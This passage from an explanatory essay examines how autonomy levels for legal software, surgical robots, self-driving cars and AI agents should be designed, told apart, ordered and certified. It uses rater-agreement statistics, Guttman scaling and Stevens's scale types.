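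Similar reasoning can justify keeping an empty level, such as Level 4 or 5 of the surgical scale, because people may need to prepare for a dangerous system before anyone builds it. One of the optional stopping rules that Nickerson and colleagues suggest requires at least one object in every category, so it would remove both levels.

The FDA currently regulates all surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues report speculation that it might treat Level 4 and 5 robots as high-risk, which would require its most stringent form of approval. A company planning such a robot would want to know, years before the first one reached a hospital, where Level 4 begins.

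Zheng and colleagues also keep levels they expect people to use rarely. They expect most AI agents to operate at the lowest three of their five permission levels. The top two require much stronger justification and safeguards. A company that merged the top three levels would no longer have a boundary showing where those extra requirements begin.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Eliot responds to the worry that seven levels might be too many by noting that seven fits psychology's "magical number 7", plus or minus two. He suggests that his scale has just the right number of levels.

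The phrase comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. (He is not the Christopher Miller who objected to dividing automation into levels at all.) The part of the article closest to rating a system covers absolute judgment, in which people assign one thing at a time to a category by sight, sound or another sense. In one experiment, listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch but made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six pitches perfectly. The equivalent number was about four for the saltiness of water and between 10 and 15 for the position of a marker along a line.

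George Miller also discussed memory span, which is about seven words or digits, and the number of objects people can count at a glance. He suspected that the repeated sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later research has mostly found smaller limits for memory. *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) puts the limit at about three items for adults who must attend to a group all at once. Cowan's earlier article, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), supports a limit of three to five chunks, or meaningful units. For example, the letters FBICIAUSA are nine items but only three chunks for someone who knows the abbreviations. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource.

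Neither number from these experiments is a good guide to how many levels a scale should have, because people use scales under different conditions. Someone rating a legal product can read the definitions and spend an afternoon on the rating. A buyer usually needs to know about only one or two levels and can look up the rest. If four were the maximum, Eliot's scale and the six driving levels would both fail.

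The limits also depend on how the material is organized. When tones varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds. Designers often define levels by several features too, such as whether a car steers, watches the road and handles its own failures. People can also group levels into chunks. For example, Eliot's seven levels divide naturally into ordinary tools, an in-between level and three autonomous levels.

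Psychologists were already using seven-point rating scales in 1956 because they felt that finer categories added little, and George Miller thought the results for pitch gave this intuition some support. This may be relevant when people rate a system's autonomy by general impression, but it matters less if the levels have clear definitions. Cowan cites studies in which training improved absolute judgment, and says this works if people can link their judgments to a stable frame of reference. A written definition could plausibly provide that frame.

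Even a firm limit on memory would only set a maximum number of levels, so it couldn't show that a scale with four useful levels needed three more. The rule can also support very different designs. Nickerson and colleagues suggest it as a possible limit on the number of dimensions in a taxonomy, and five to nine dimensions with only two categories each would produce 32 to 512 combinations. In another email to Cowan, George Miller said he had occasionally commented on the article when someone who "apparently hadn't read it" over-generalized its conclusions.

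### Five levels or a single threshold

Zheng and colleagues give a more practical reason for using five permission levels. At ExxonMobil, they found that five struck a balance between separating meaningfully different kinds of autonomy and keeping reviews manageable. They don't report comparing five levels with four or six, and they accept that other organizations may need a different number.

Their levels do well on the merge test, however, because a person has a different job at each one. The informal names reflect this: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". A manager could use these differences to decide what training staff need, which is a stronger argument for five levels than any limit on memory.

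A law may need only two levels. If a legislature wants to decide one thing, such as whether the person in the driver's seat is legally the driver, it needs one boundary, and the formula above gives *n* = 1 + 1 = 2. Some US states do this for automated driving by setting a single threshold at roughly Level 3. Engineers can still use all six levels, since the legal question depends only on which side of the threshold a vehicle is on.

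The FDA hasn't needed even one boundary between autonomy levels to approve surgical robots so far. All 49 robots were in the same risk class, and the route to market didn't follow the level of autonomy. Most went through a process that relies on similarity to a device already on sale. Five went through a separate process for devices with no such predecessor, but four of those were Level 1 and the other was Level 2. If the FDA put Level 4 and 5 robots in a higher risk class, it would create a single threshold.

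A single threshold is simple, but it makes a lot depend on which side of one boundary a robot falls. Lee and colleagues warn that the stricter approval process takes significantly more time and money and could keep smaller companies out of the market. Manufacturers would have a strong incentive to stay below Level 4, and they might need only a small change to do so. A Level 4 robot picks the best plan and asks the surgeon to approve it, while a Level 3 robot offers plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise. A company might be able to move its robot down a level by adding a screen with two alternatives, even if surgeons nearly always chose the one at the top.

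## Telling levels apart and preventing false claims

A level set can cover every system with no superfluous levels and still leave two lawyers arguing about which level a product has reached. Eliot's ninth criterion, differentiability, addresses this problem. It has two parts:

- Each object has at most one level. In the notation used for completeness, no object *o* is in both *E*(ℓ) and *E*(*m*) if ℓ and *m* are different levels.
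- Competent raters with the same information about an object choose the same level.

Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen treat mutual exclusiveness and reliability as separate attributes, and a set of levels can have one without the other. Suppose Level A is for legal programs that make mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, and Level B is for all other legal programs. No program can be at both levels, but raters who have no record of the mistakes would have to guess which level applies. Conversely, two levels might overlap on paper while raters who trained together always resolve the overlap in the same way, which an outsider couldn't learn from the definitions.

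### Levels M and O

Eliot imagines a set with a level M and a level O that nobody can readily tell apart. His argument for merging them has four steps:

1. If nobody can distinguish M from O, nobody can show that a vendor has claimed the wrong one.
2. Vendors will therefore claim whichever level they like.
3. A label that vendors choose freely doesn't tell buyers what they are getting.
4. The designer should therefore merge M and O.

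This works if the two definitions mean the same thing in different words. But people also complain that they can't tell two levels apart when the boundary is only vague, and levels with a vague boundary can still be different. For example, most men are clearly bald or clearly not, even though no exact number of hairs separates the two groups.

Suppose lawyers must substantially rewrite contracts drafted by M programs but only lightly edit those drafted by O programs. "Substantially" is vague, so raters are unsure about 10 of the 100 programs on the market. Merging the levels would remove those 10 doubts but also discard 90 correct labels. If the raters were unsure about all 100, merging would lose nothing. Eliot's argument therefore depends on how many systems are in doubt, which he doesn't discuss.

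A vague boundary between autonomy levels does more harm than the vague boundary between bald and not bald, because vendors can change their products to exploit it. A vendor whose program is clearly at M could improve it just enough to make its level doubtful, then claim the higher level, O. One solution is to assign the lower level whenever raters disagree, which leaves the boundary vague but stops vendors from benefiting from it.

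SAE International does something similar at the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 of its driving standard. Some Level 3 features can bring a car to a safe stop without help in certain circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder. A feature that relies on a person even sometimes is Level 3, no matter how often it can stop safely on its own, so all in-between cases get the lower level.

### Four ways to draw a boundary

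How easily raters can tell levels apart depends on what the designer uses to separate them.

| Boundary | Example | What a rater has to find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Plain-language queries (Eliot's Level 2) or knowledge-based systems (his Level 3) | How the software works inside | Techniques change, and one technique can do many jobs |
| Function | Steering or speed (driving Level 1) or both (Level 2) | Which parts of the task the system performs | Someone has to divide the task into parts |
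| Human role | The user approves actions or only observes | What the design requires of the person | A change of settings can change the role |
| Failure handling | A person takes over (driving Level 3) or the system stops safely (Level 4) | What happens when something goes wrong | Failures may be rare and hard to test |

A system's level can depend on what a scale uses to separate its levels. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents several scales. One is based on human oversight, where a person approves each action at level 2 but only learns about actions afterward at level 4. Another is based on how long the agent's task would take a person, with several minutes at level 2 and a full day at level 4. An agent that does a day's work but waits for approval at every step would be level 2 on the oversight scale and level 4 on the task scale. Both ratings could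 be correct, so readers need to know which kind of scale a rating comes from to interpret it.

Failure handling makes a sharp boundary between levels because it assigns a duty to either the person or the system. But levels that are distinct by definition can still be hard to tell apart in practice. SAE International says that its levels are mutually exclusive, and logically they are, but it also says that no complete set of tests can conclusively verify a feature's level. An outside rater who has never seen the feature fail may not know whether the person or the system is supposed to handle the failure.

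### Eliot's reasonableness test

Eliot's Levels 1 to 3 have the weakest kind of boundary because he illustrates them mainly with techniques, even though he meant to avoid discussing techniques. Machine learning appears at both Level 2 and Level 3, so those levels must differ in the software's task, which is predicting case outcomes at Level 2 and legal reasoning at Level 3. But predicting how a court will rule arguably involves legal reasoning, so a vendor of prediction software could claim Level 3 without obviously lying.

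Eliot expects disputes like this, because vendors would rather have their products at Level 2 than at Level 1. He would prefer an "ironclad" set of metrics. He also considers listing every kind of legal technology at each level, so that people could look a product up. He concludes that neither approach tends to work for autonomy levels, and a list would also need updating whenever someone invented a new kind of product.

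That leaves his "reasonableness test", which appeals to the spirit of the levels. Courts apply similar standards, such as whether someone in a negligence case took reasonable care. This works tolerably well because a judge or jury has the authority to decide, both sides present evidence, and earlier decisions guide later ones. Eliot's scale has none of these, so a vendor and a buyer can reasonably disagree about a product and have nobody to settle the matter.

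### A legal task for a current agent

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) considered 95 AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and documented 30. They considered Harvey Agents, from Counsel AI Corporation, but gave it no level because the index excludes specialized products such as legal analysis agents. The index does include ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose agent that law firms could also use. It works with websites through a virtual browser and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout.

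Suppose a lawyer asks it to look up one state's rules on security deposits and draft a letter demanding a client's deposit back. Three raters could place it at three of Eliot's levels:

| Rater's reasoning | Level |
|---|---|
| It responds to plain-language queries, which is one of Eliot's examples of Level 2 | 2 |
| It applies deep learning to legal reasoning, which is one of his examples of Level 3 | 3 |
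| It does the whole job alone, about as well as a lawyer, in one area of law | 4 |

The raters who chose Levels 2 and 3 could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about the level, because Eliot's examples support both levels. Only a better definition would resolve this. The case for Level 4 depends partly on evidence, which the firm could gather by asking experienced lawyers to compare the agent's letters with letters from human lawyers, without telling them which were which. Even if the agent did well, the raters would still have to decide whether security deposits in one state are a large enough area of law for Level 4.

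### Why there is no Level 2.5

Eliot rules out fractional levels such as Level 2.5, which people may be tempted to use for software that is at Level 2 but close to Level 3. He has tried to make each level distinct, and he notes that most frameworks don't allow fractions either.

SAE International explains more fully that fractional levels would blur the strict division of roles between the person and the system. Someone who heard that a car was Level 2.5 wouldn't know whether to watch the road constantly, as at Level 2, or just be ready to take over, as at Level 3.

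The meaning of the half is also unclear. A vendor might mean that a product works at Level 3 half the time, that it meets half the requirements for Level 3, or that it should reach Level 3 next year. In each case the vendor gets some credit for a level the product hasn't reached.

Whole numbers leave out real differences. A Level 3 feature that can usually stop the car safely is better than one that never can, but both get the same number. A short note can add the missing detail, for example "Level 3, stops by itself where there is a clear shoulder". Unlike "Level 3.5", the note gives the driver specific information without weakening the rule about who must be ready to take over.

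A range of levels is different from a fractional level. Staufer and colleagues rate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at Levels 1 to 4 on the five-level scale based on the user's role. It works much like a simple chatbot in planning mode, but it can take many steps without asking when automatic approval is on. Each mode could have its own whole-number level, as each feature of a car does.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

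The second part of differentiability, agreement between raters, needs a measure. The percentage of objects on which two raters agree is too generous, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, the share of objects that both raters gave the same level. The chance agreement, *pₑ*, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned levels at random but used each level as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

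Suppose two lawyers, A and B, independently sort 100 products into three levels:

| | B: Level 1 | B: Level 2 | B: Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Level 1** | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| **A: Level 2** | 4 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| **A: Level 3** | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 36 + 14 + 18 = 68 products, so *pₒ* is 0.68. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.66, or about 0.52.

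Most of the disagreements are between Levels 2 and 3, so the designer might merge those two. Here is how that compares with the alternatives:

| Choice | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three levels | 68% | 34% | 0.52 |
| Merge Levels 2 and 3 | 92% | 52% | 0.83 |
| Merge Levels 1 and 2 | 76% | 58% | 0.43 |
| Merge all three | 100% | 100% | Undefined |

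Merging levels never reduces the observed agreement, so a designer who looked only at that column would end up with a single level. Kappa is a better guide because it falls if the designer merges the wrong pair.

Merging Levels 2 and 3 raises kappa to 0.83, but buyers can no longer tell products at those two levels apart. The designer can judge how much information they lose from the 56 products that both lawyers placed at either Level 2 or Level 3. The lawyers agreed on the exact level of 32 of them, which gives a kappa of only 0.14. That is little better than chance, so buyers lose very little reliable information.

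Lawyers may fail to tell Level 2 products from Level 3 products even when the products differ. If a lawyer has to check everything Level 2 software does, while Level 3 software can work unsupervised until it asks for help, the difference matters to a law firm, and a test based on what people do at each level would keep the two separate. The designer should then rewrite the definitions and ask the lawyers to rate the products again, merging the levels only if the lawyers still can't tell them apart.

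Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If the levels form an order, confusing Level 1 with Level 3 is usually worse than confusing Level 1 with Level 2, and weighted kappa allows for this:

κ*w* = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼ* *oᵢⱼ*) / (Σ *wᵢⱼ* *eᵢⱼ*)

In this formula, *oᵢⱼ* is the share of objects that one rater put at level *i* and the other at level *j*, and *eᵢⱼ* is the share expected by chance. The weight *wᵢⱼ* is zero when the raters agree and grows with the distance between their ratings. If the weight equals the number of levels between the ratings, the two sums in the example are 0.32 and 0.90, and weighted kappa is 0.64. If the weight equals the square of the number of levels, weighted kappa is 0.77. The same ratings can therefore produce 0.52, 0.64 or 0.77, so designers should choose the weights before they see the results.

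Kappa also depends on how evenly the objects are spread across the levels. Of the 49 surgical robots discussed earlier, 42 were at Level 1. Two raters who both used the levels in those proportions would agree on about 75% of the robots by chance, so agreeing on 90% would give a kappa of only 0.61. If the robots were spread evenly over three levels, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.85.

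### Studies with several raters

Cihon and colleagues had three researchers rate ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. The raters read the source code instead of running the agents, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of an agent causing harm during testing. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes of autonomy.

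Some of the rules required almost no judgment. For example, an application scored lower on autonomy if AutoGen's human input setting was "always", in the middle if it was "terminate" (the agent continues until the user tells it to stop), and higher if it was "never".

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, and found an overall value of 0.64. The last column below shows the number of applications at each score after the raters reached consensus.

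| Attribute | Question | Kappa | Lower / middle / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | How fixed are the interactions between agents? | 0.67 | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | When does the system consult a person? | 0.65 | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Environment | What can the system reach? | 0.60 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Observability | Can people see what it is doing? | 0.47 | 5 / 5 / 0 |
| Actions | What can it do? | 0.30 | 0 / 2 / 8 |

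Cihon and colleagues describe the overall agreement as substantial, but agreement on the last three attributes fell below that standard. Actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen. Observability was hard to rate because an ordinary user may learn nothing from a log that helps a developer find bugs.

However, the low kappa for actions may exaggerate the disagreement between raters, because eight of the ten applications were at the highest level, which made chance agreement high. If the individual ratings had roughly the same spread as the consensus scores, chance agreement would be about 68%, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same estimate for orchestration, which had the highest kappa, is about 80%. With only ten applications, a few different ratings could also change any of these figures considerably.

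Staufer and colleagues' study was larger but provides less evidence about agreement. Seven of them filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, including its level of autonomy, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them through discussion.

That figure isn't comparable with kappa. Reviewers who check an existing answer are more likely to accept it than to reach it independently, and the count covers simple facts, such as a product's price, as well as levels. Many of the ratings are also ranges. ChatGPT Agent, for example, is rated at Levels 2 to 4, and it is hard to disagree with a rating that covers more than half of the scale.

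The index also shows that raters need conventions for what to rate, as well as definitions of the levels. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default, but some of its agents can run without approval when an event triggers them. Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable agent that a user could readily set up on each platform, so they placed deployed Breeze agents at Level 5. Raters who went by the default settings would probably have chosen a lower level, even if they agreed on how the product works.

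### Inflated claims and tiny domains

Eliot's seventh criterion, foolproofness, deals with people who, unlike the raters in these studies, are not trying to get the levels right. He accepts that no set of levels will stop every vendor from making false claims, so the aim is to make such claims harder to make and easier to expose. Clear requirements also help honest vendors avoid misjudging their own products.

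Narrowing the domain may be the easiest way to inflate a claim on Eliot's scale. Level 4 requires software to work alone within some area of law, but Eliot sets no minimum size for that area. He points out that people could keep subdividing law until claiming autonomy in one subdomain would be "nearly trivial". A program that only completes the form for appealing one kind of parking ticket in one town might qualify. Its vendor could then advertise it as "Level 4 legal AI", the same label a product that handles most of bankruptcy law might carry.

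Eliot leaves the definition of domains to future research, arguing that people use the driving standard even though it doesn't define its domains either. But that standard at least has a rule that the operating conditions should be stated with the level. Eliot could adopt this rule, so that a vendor would have to write, for example, "Level 4, parking appeals in one town".

He could also require a minimum breadth, such as half of the tasks a lawyer in the field usually handles. This would stop a vendor from claiming Level 4 in traffic law for the parking program, but somebody would have to count the tasks. The vendor could meet the minimum by splitting the tasks its program does well into many small ones and lumping the rest together.

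Vendors can also call a system an "agent" to suggest a high level of autonomy without claiming a numbered level that a rater could check. Lassiter and Bent point out that people use the word both for a system that calls tools and for one that independently pursues an objective over several steps.

### Who assigns the level

Under the driving standard, the manufacturer determines a feature's level. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and express what the designers intended. The manufacturer knows how it designed and tested the feature, and outsiders have no complete test for determining its level.

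This makes a level hard to disprove. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. The failure could be a defect in a real Level 5 feature or a sign that the manufacturer exaggerated, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

The manufacturer can't assign a feature any level it likes, though. SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over when something goes wrong. This feature is Level 3, whatever the manufacturer calls it, because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. Evidence of which tasks the person and the system each perform can therefore disprove a claimed level, even if evidence of poor performance can't.

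Manufacturers may also claim too low a level. A manufacturer that wants to avoid stricter rules for Level 4 could describe its feature as Level 3 and tell drivers to stay ready to take over, even if it designed the feature never to need them. Eliot's definition of foolproofness covers only inflated claims, but a low claim can mislead a regulator just as badly.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the scale based on user roles, describe how certification of the kind Eliot suggested could work for AI agents. A third party would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. The process has four steps:

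1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The certifier runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, the certifier issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. The developer applies for renewal when the agent's specifications or environment change.

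The certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. Feng and colleagues think reading the code, as Cihon and colleagues did, could serve as a preliminary check but misses how the agent and its user interact.

They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success threshold, *T*, a user gives it more help in each round, starting with simple approvals and moving on to advice. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach *T*.

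An agent's level can depend heavily on the choice of *T*. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It would be Level 5 if *T* were 50%, Level 4 if *T* were 80% and Level 3 if *T* were 90%. Certifiers would need to agree on a threshold, or they could certify the same agent at different levels.

The test also fits the scale awkwardly because it measures capability as well as autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A Level 5 agent gives its user no way to get involved, so if it often failed, help could not raise its score to *T*, and the test would give it no level.

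The certificates might not protect buyers of legal software from exaggerated claims. A certificate sets a maximum level, which is useful to someone worried about an agent acting without permission. But the vendors Eliot describes exaggerate, and a certificate that an agent goes no higher than Level 4 wouldn't expose a product that only reaches Level 2. Buyers also need evidence that an agent reaches at least a certain level, which the assisted evaluation could provide because it shows what the agent achieves with little or no help.

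Keeping certificates valid would be difficult too. According to Feng and colleagues, a new tool can change how an agent behaves and so invalidate its certificate. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they documented support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A customer who connected a new tool could void the certificate without the developer knowing. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal process for minor updates, but it would help only if somebody reported the change.

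It isn't clear who should apply on platforms like HubSpot's, because neither the platform nor its business customer could write a complete autonomy case alone. The customer decides which actions need approval but can't inspect the underlying model, and the platform can't anticipate every use.

Certifiers might also have poor incentives. If developers choose and pay them, a lenient certifier will attract more business than a strict one. A government agency wouldn't have to compete for customers, but it could struggle to keep up with renewals. Outside testing is still uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only 3 of the 30 agents, and 23 were fully closed source, so outsiders couldn't inspect their code without the developer's cooperation.

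Legal liability is another possible remedy, since it would discourage false claims without anyone having to test each new version in advance. Eliot mentions that a vendor who claims Level 4 could face legal trouble if the product doesn't qualify, and he worries that this would discourage vendors from using the levels at all. A customer who sued would also have to prove that the product wasn't Level 4. That would be much easier if Level 4 had a minimum breadth and a clear rule about who handles failures than if the court had to judge the spirit of the levels.

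## Logical progression: whether levels must form an order

Eliot's tenth criterion, logical progression, requires the levels to be ordered from lower to higher. A vendor can exaggerate a product's level only if such an order exists. Eliot calls this criterion perhaps one of the most controversial of the ten, though he doesn't name anyone who disputes it.

He imagines someone randomly shuffling a set of ten levels. Like the shuffled driving levels discussed earlier, these could still classify products, but people would find them harder to learn and apply. He therefore prefers an order wherever a designer can find one. On this view, order matters only because it helps with other criteria, such as usefulness.

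Eliot also warns against forcing levels into an order that doesn't suit them, which he considers little better than a random arrangement and perhaps worse. He doesn't say why it could be worse, but one plausible reason is that people who trust a false order won't look up each definition, as they would if the numbers were obviously random. A lawyer might then check Level 3 software less than Level 2 software, wrongly believing that it needs less checking.

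### Order, inclusion and equal steps

Someone who calls a set of levels a progression could mean any of these things:

- Order: each level has more of something than the level below it.
- Inclusion: a system at each level can do everything that systems at the level below can do, and something else as well.
- Equal steps: the increase from one level to the next is always the same size.

Inclusion always puts levels in order, but levels can also be ordered without it. Age groups, for example, run from younger to older, but nobody in their forties is also in their thirties.

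Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how freely their numbers can change without losing information. He was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether human sensation is measurable, and had disagreed mainly about what measurement is.

| Scale | What the numbers tell you | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are of the same kind | Swapping any two numbers | Football players' numbers |
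| Ordinal | Which thing has more | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | How much more it has | Changing the unit or the zero point | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | How many times more it has | Changing the unit | Length |

In Stevens's classification of scales, levels without an order are nominal, ordered levels are ordinal, and ordered levels with equal steps form an interval scale. Inclusion isn't one of his types, so it needs a separate test.

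The type of scale affects which calculations make sense for the ratings. Suppose one law firm has three programs at Levels 1, 1 and 3, and another has three programs at Level 2. The second firm has the higher average, 2 against 1.67. If the designer renumbers the levels 1, 20 and 100, keeping their order, the averages become 34 for the first firm and 20 for the second, so the first firm now looks more automated. The second firm still has the higher median, because the middle program stays in the middle under any numbering that keeps the order.

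Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal ratings often gives useful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Weighted kappa has the same weakness when its weights equal the number of levels between two ratings, because confusing Levels 1 and 2 then counts the same as confusing Levels 2 and 3. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject Stevens's scale types. Even if they are right, the two law firms would still change places.

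### Why several facets may not give an order

If systems differ in only one facet, such as how many hours they can run unsupervised, any two of them either tie or have a clear order. With two facets, some pairs may have no order. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every facet and higher on at least one. Suppose system A scores 2 for independence and 3 for range of tasks, while system B scores 3 and 2. Neither dominates the other, although a system that scored 3 and 3 would dominate both. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

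A designer who wants to rank A against B has to decide how much each facet matters. If the weights are *w*₁ for independence and *w*₂ for range, the difference between their total scores is

(2*w*₁ + 3*w*₂) − (3*w*₁ + 2*w*₂) = *w*₂ − *w*₁

A ranks higher if range has the larger weight, and B ranks higher if independence does. Nothing in the scores themselves settles the matter.

Equal weights are also a choice. When Liu and colleagues average an agent's scores on twelve risk facets, they treat one step up in autonomy as canceling one step down in data sensitivity. A hospital might not accept that trade. (Their rule about the highest score ends up deciding the risk tier, but that rule is a choice too.)

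Adding facets increases the share of pairs that nobody can rank without such a choice. Two facets with five values each give 25 combinations of scores, or 300 pairs. In 100 of those pairs (33%), neither combination dominates. The share rises to 58% with three such facets, and to about 97% with the eight facets that Porter and colleagues score from 0 to 5. Real systems may be easier to rank, because a system that is strong on one facet is often strong on others.

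*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. In its example, NASA's early Mars rovers had advanced abilities, but a large team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have been so costly. The opposite happens when people leave a machine alone in a situation it can't handle. The rover is more capable but the other machine has more freedom, so it isn't clear which is more autonomous.

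Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that autonomy levels "aren't consistently ordinal". That is a good objection to a scale that mixes the two facets, but it doesn't rule out ordering systems by self-directedness alone, provided the label makes clear what the scale leaves out.

### Guttman's test for inclusion

In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman devised a test that can show whether a set of abilities is cumulative. The designer makes a table with a row for each system and a column for each ability, with the columns running from the most common ability to the least, and records which abilities each system has. If every system with a rarer ability also has all the more common ones, each row is a run of yeses followed by a run of noes. You can then tell which abilities a system has from how many it has.

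An error is an answer that breaks this pattern. Designers can count errors in more than one way, and the count here is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the row to fit. The formula is

reproducibility = 1 − errors / total responses

Here is how it might work for six legal programs:

| Program | Finds relevant law | Drafts documents | Checks drafts for mistakes | Files without approval | Errors |
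|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| F | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |

With 2 errors in 24 responses, reproducibility is 1 − 2/24, or about 0.92. Researchers often accept 0.90, and by that standard a designer could turn the abilities into levels numbered 0 to 4.

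The two errors still matter. Program E fits equally well at Level 1, if the designer ignores that it can check, or at Level 3, if the designer ignores that it cannot draft. Program F fits best at Level 0, the level for programs with none of the abilities, even though it sends documents to court without a lawyer's approval and is arguably the program that most needs a warning label. Because the test counts every error equally, a designer should look at which systems break the pattern as well as how many.

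Reproducibility can also be high just because most programs have the same answer for each ability. If nearly every program can find the law and almost none can file documents alone, most rows will fit the cumulative pattern anyway. One check is to guess the most common answer for each ability and see how many guesses are right. In this example, 15 of the 24 are right, or 0.63. The cumulative pattern gets more right than that, so it does add information.

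### What the driving standard says about order

The driving standard (SAE International, 2021) describes level assignments as "nominal, rather than ordinal" in the heading of one note. If "nominal" has Stevens's sense, the numbers 2 and 5 could be swapped without any loss. That is hard to believe, because the system takes on one more part of the driving at each level up to Level 4. The standard also says, in another note, that the distinctions between levels provide "a step-wise progression".

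Under the heading, SAE International says only that the numbers don't imply a ranking by merit, technological sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. The levels can still be ordered by how much of the job the system takes over, which makes them ordinal in Stevens's sense.

The driving levels also come close to inclusion, since a Level 4 feature does all the driving that a Level 3 feature does and also handles the fallback. This is partly because SAE International leaves warning systems out of the standard. A collision warning system detects hazards without steering or controlling speed, so it has part of a later ability without the earlier ones, much like program F.

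The order is less natural where the standard combines the division of work with operating conditions. The enclosed airport shuttle does more of the driving than a Level 3 car on open roads, but in easier conditions, so neither ranks higher on both. The standard places the shuttle higher because it gives priority to the division of work, which is a reasonable choice for telling people what they have to do.

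### The ten levels of automation

The ten-level scale that Eliot credits to Parasuraman and colleagues is older than their paper. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. In the shortened version that Eliot quotes, different things change in different parts of the scale:

| Levels | What the computer does at successive levels | What changes |
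|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Offers no help, every option, a few options, one option | How much of the choosing it does |
| 5 and 6 | Acts if the person approves, acts unless the person vetoes in time | What the person must do to prevent the action |
| 7 to 9 | Acts and always reports, reports if asked, reports only if it decides to | What the person finds out |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | All of these |

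The order makes sense within each group, but a system can be low in one respect and high in another. Suppose a court-booking program lists every available hearing date, lets a lawyer choose one and books it without confirming the booking. It chooses as little as a Level 2 system but reports less than a Level 7 system, and no level describes it.

A defender of the scale could say that its levels are ordered by how hard it is for the person to influence the outcome. Reporting fits this idea, because someone who learns about an action may be able to undo it. The idea works less well at the lower levels. A person using a Level 4 system can reject its one suggestion and do something else, so they may have as much influence as a person with no computer.

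Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the approach in 2000 by dividing automation into four types of function: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The level of automation for each type can range from low to high, independently of the others. A program that collects and summarizes new court rulings would be high on the first two types and low on the others. One that files whatever a lawyer gives it would be high only on the last.

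The revision gives each type of function its own order, but a system no longer has a single level. Neither of these legal programs dominates the other, so a designer would again need weights to rank them.

### Five user roles

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by ordering their levels on one variable, the user's involvement. In their main example, only that involvement changes across the five levels. The agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the request is always to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

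| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example | Control lost since the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the research and asks the agent for summaries | – |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan and does some of the tasks | Sole charge of the planning |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the references | Taking over the agent's work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the report's format | Giving feedback on the plan |
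| 5 | Observer | Watches a log of the agent's activity | Approving or rejecting anything |

At Level 5, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Users lose more control at each higher level and regain none, so the levels have a kind of reverse inclusion, in which a user at a lower level has every form of control that a user at a higher level has.

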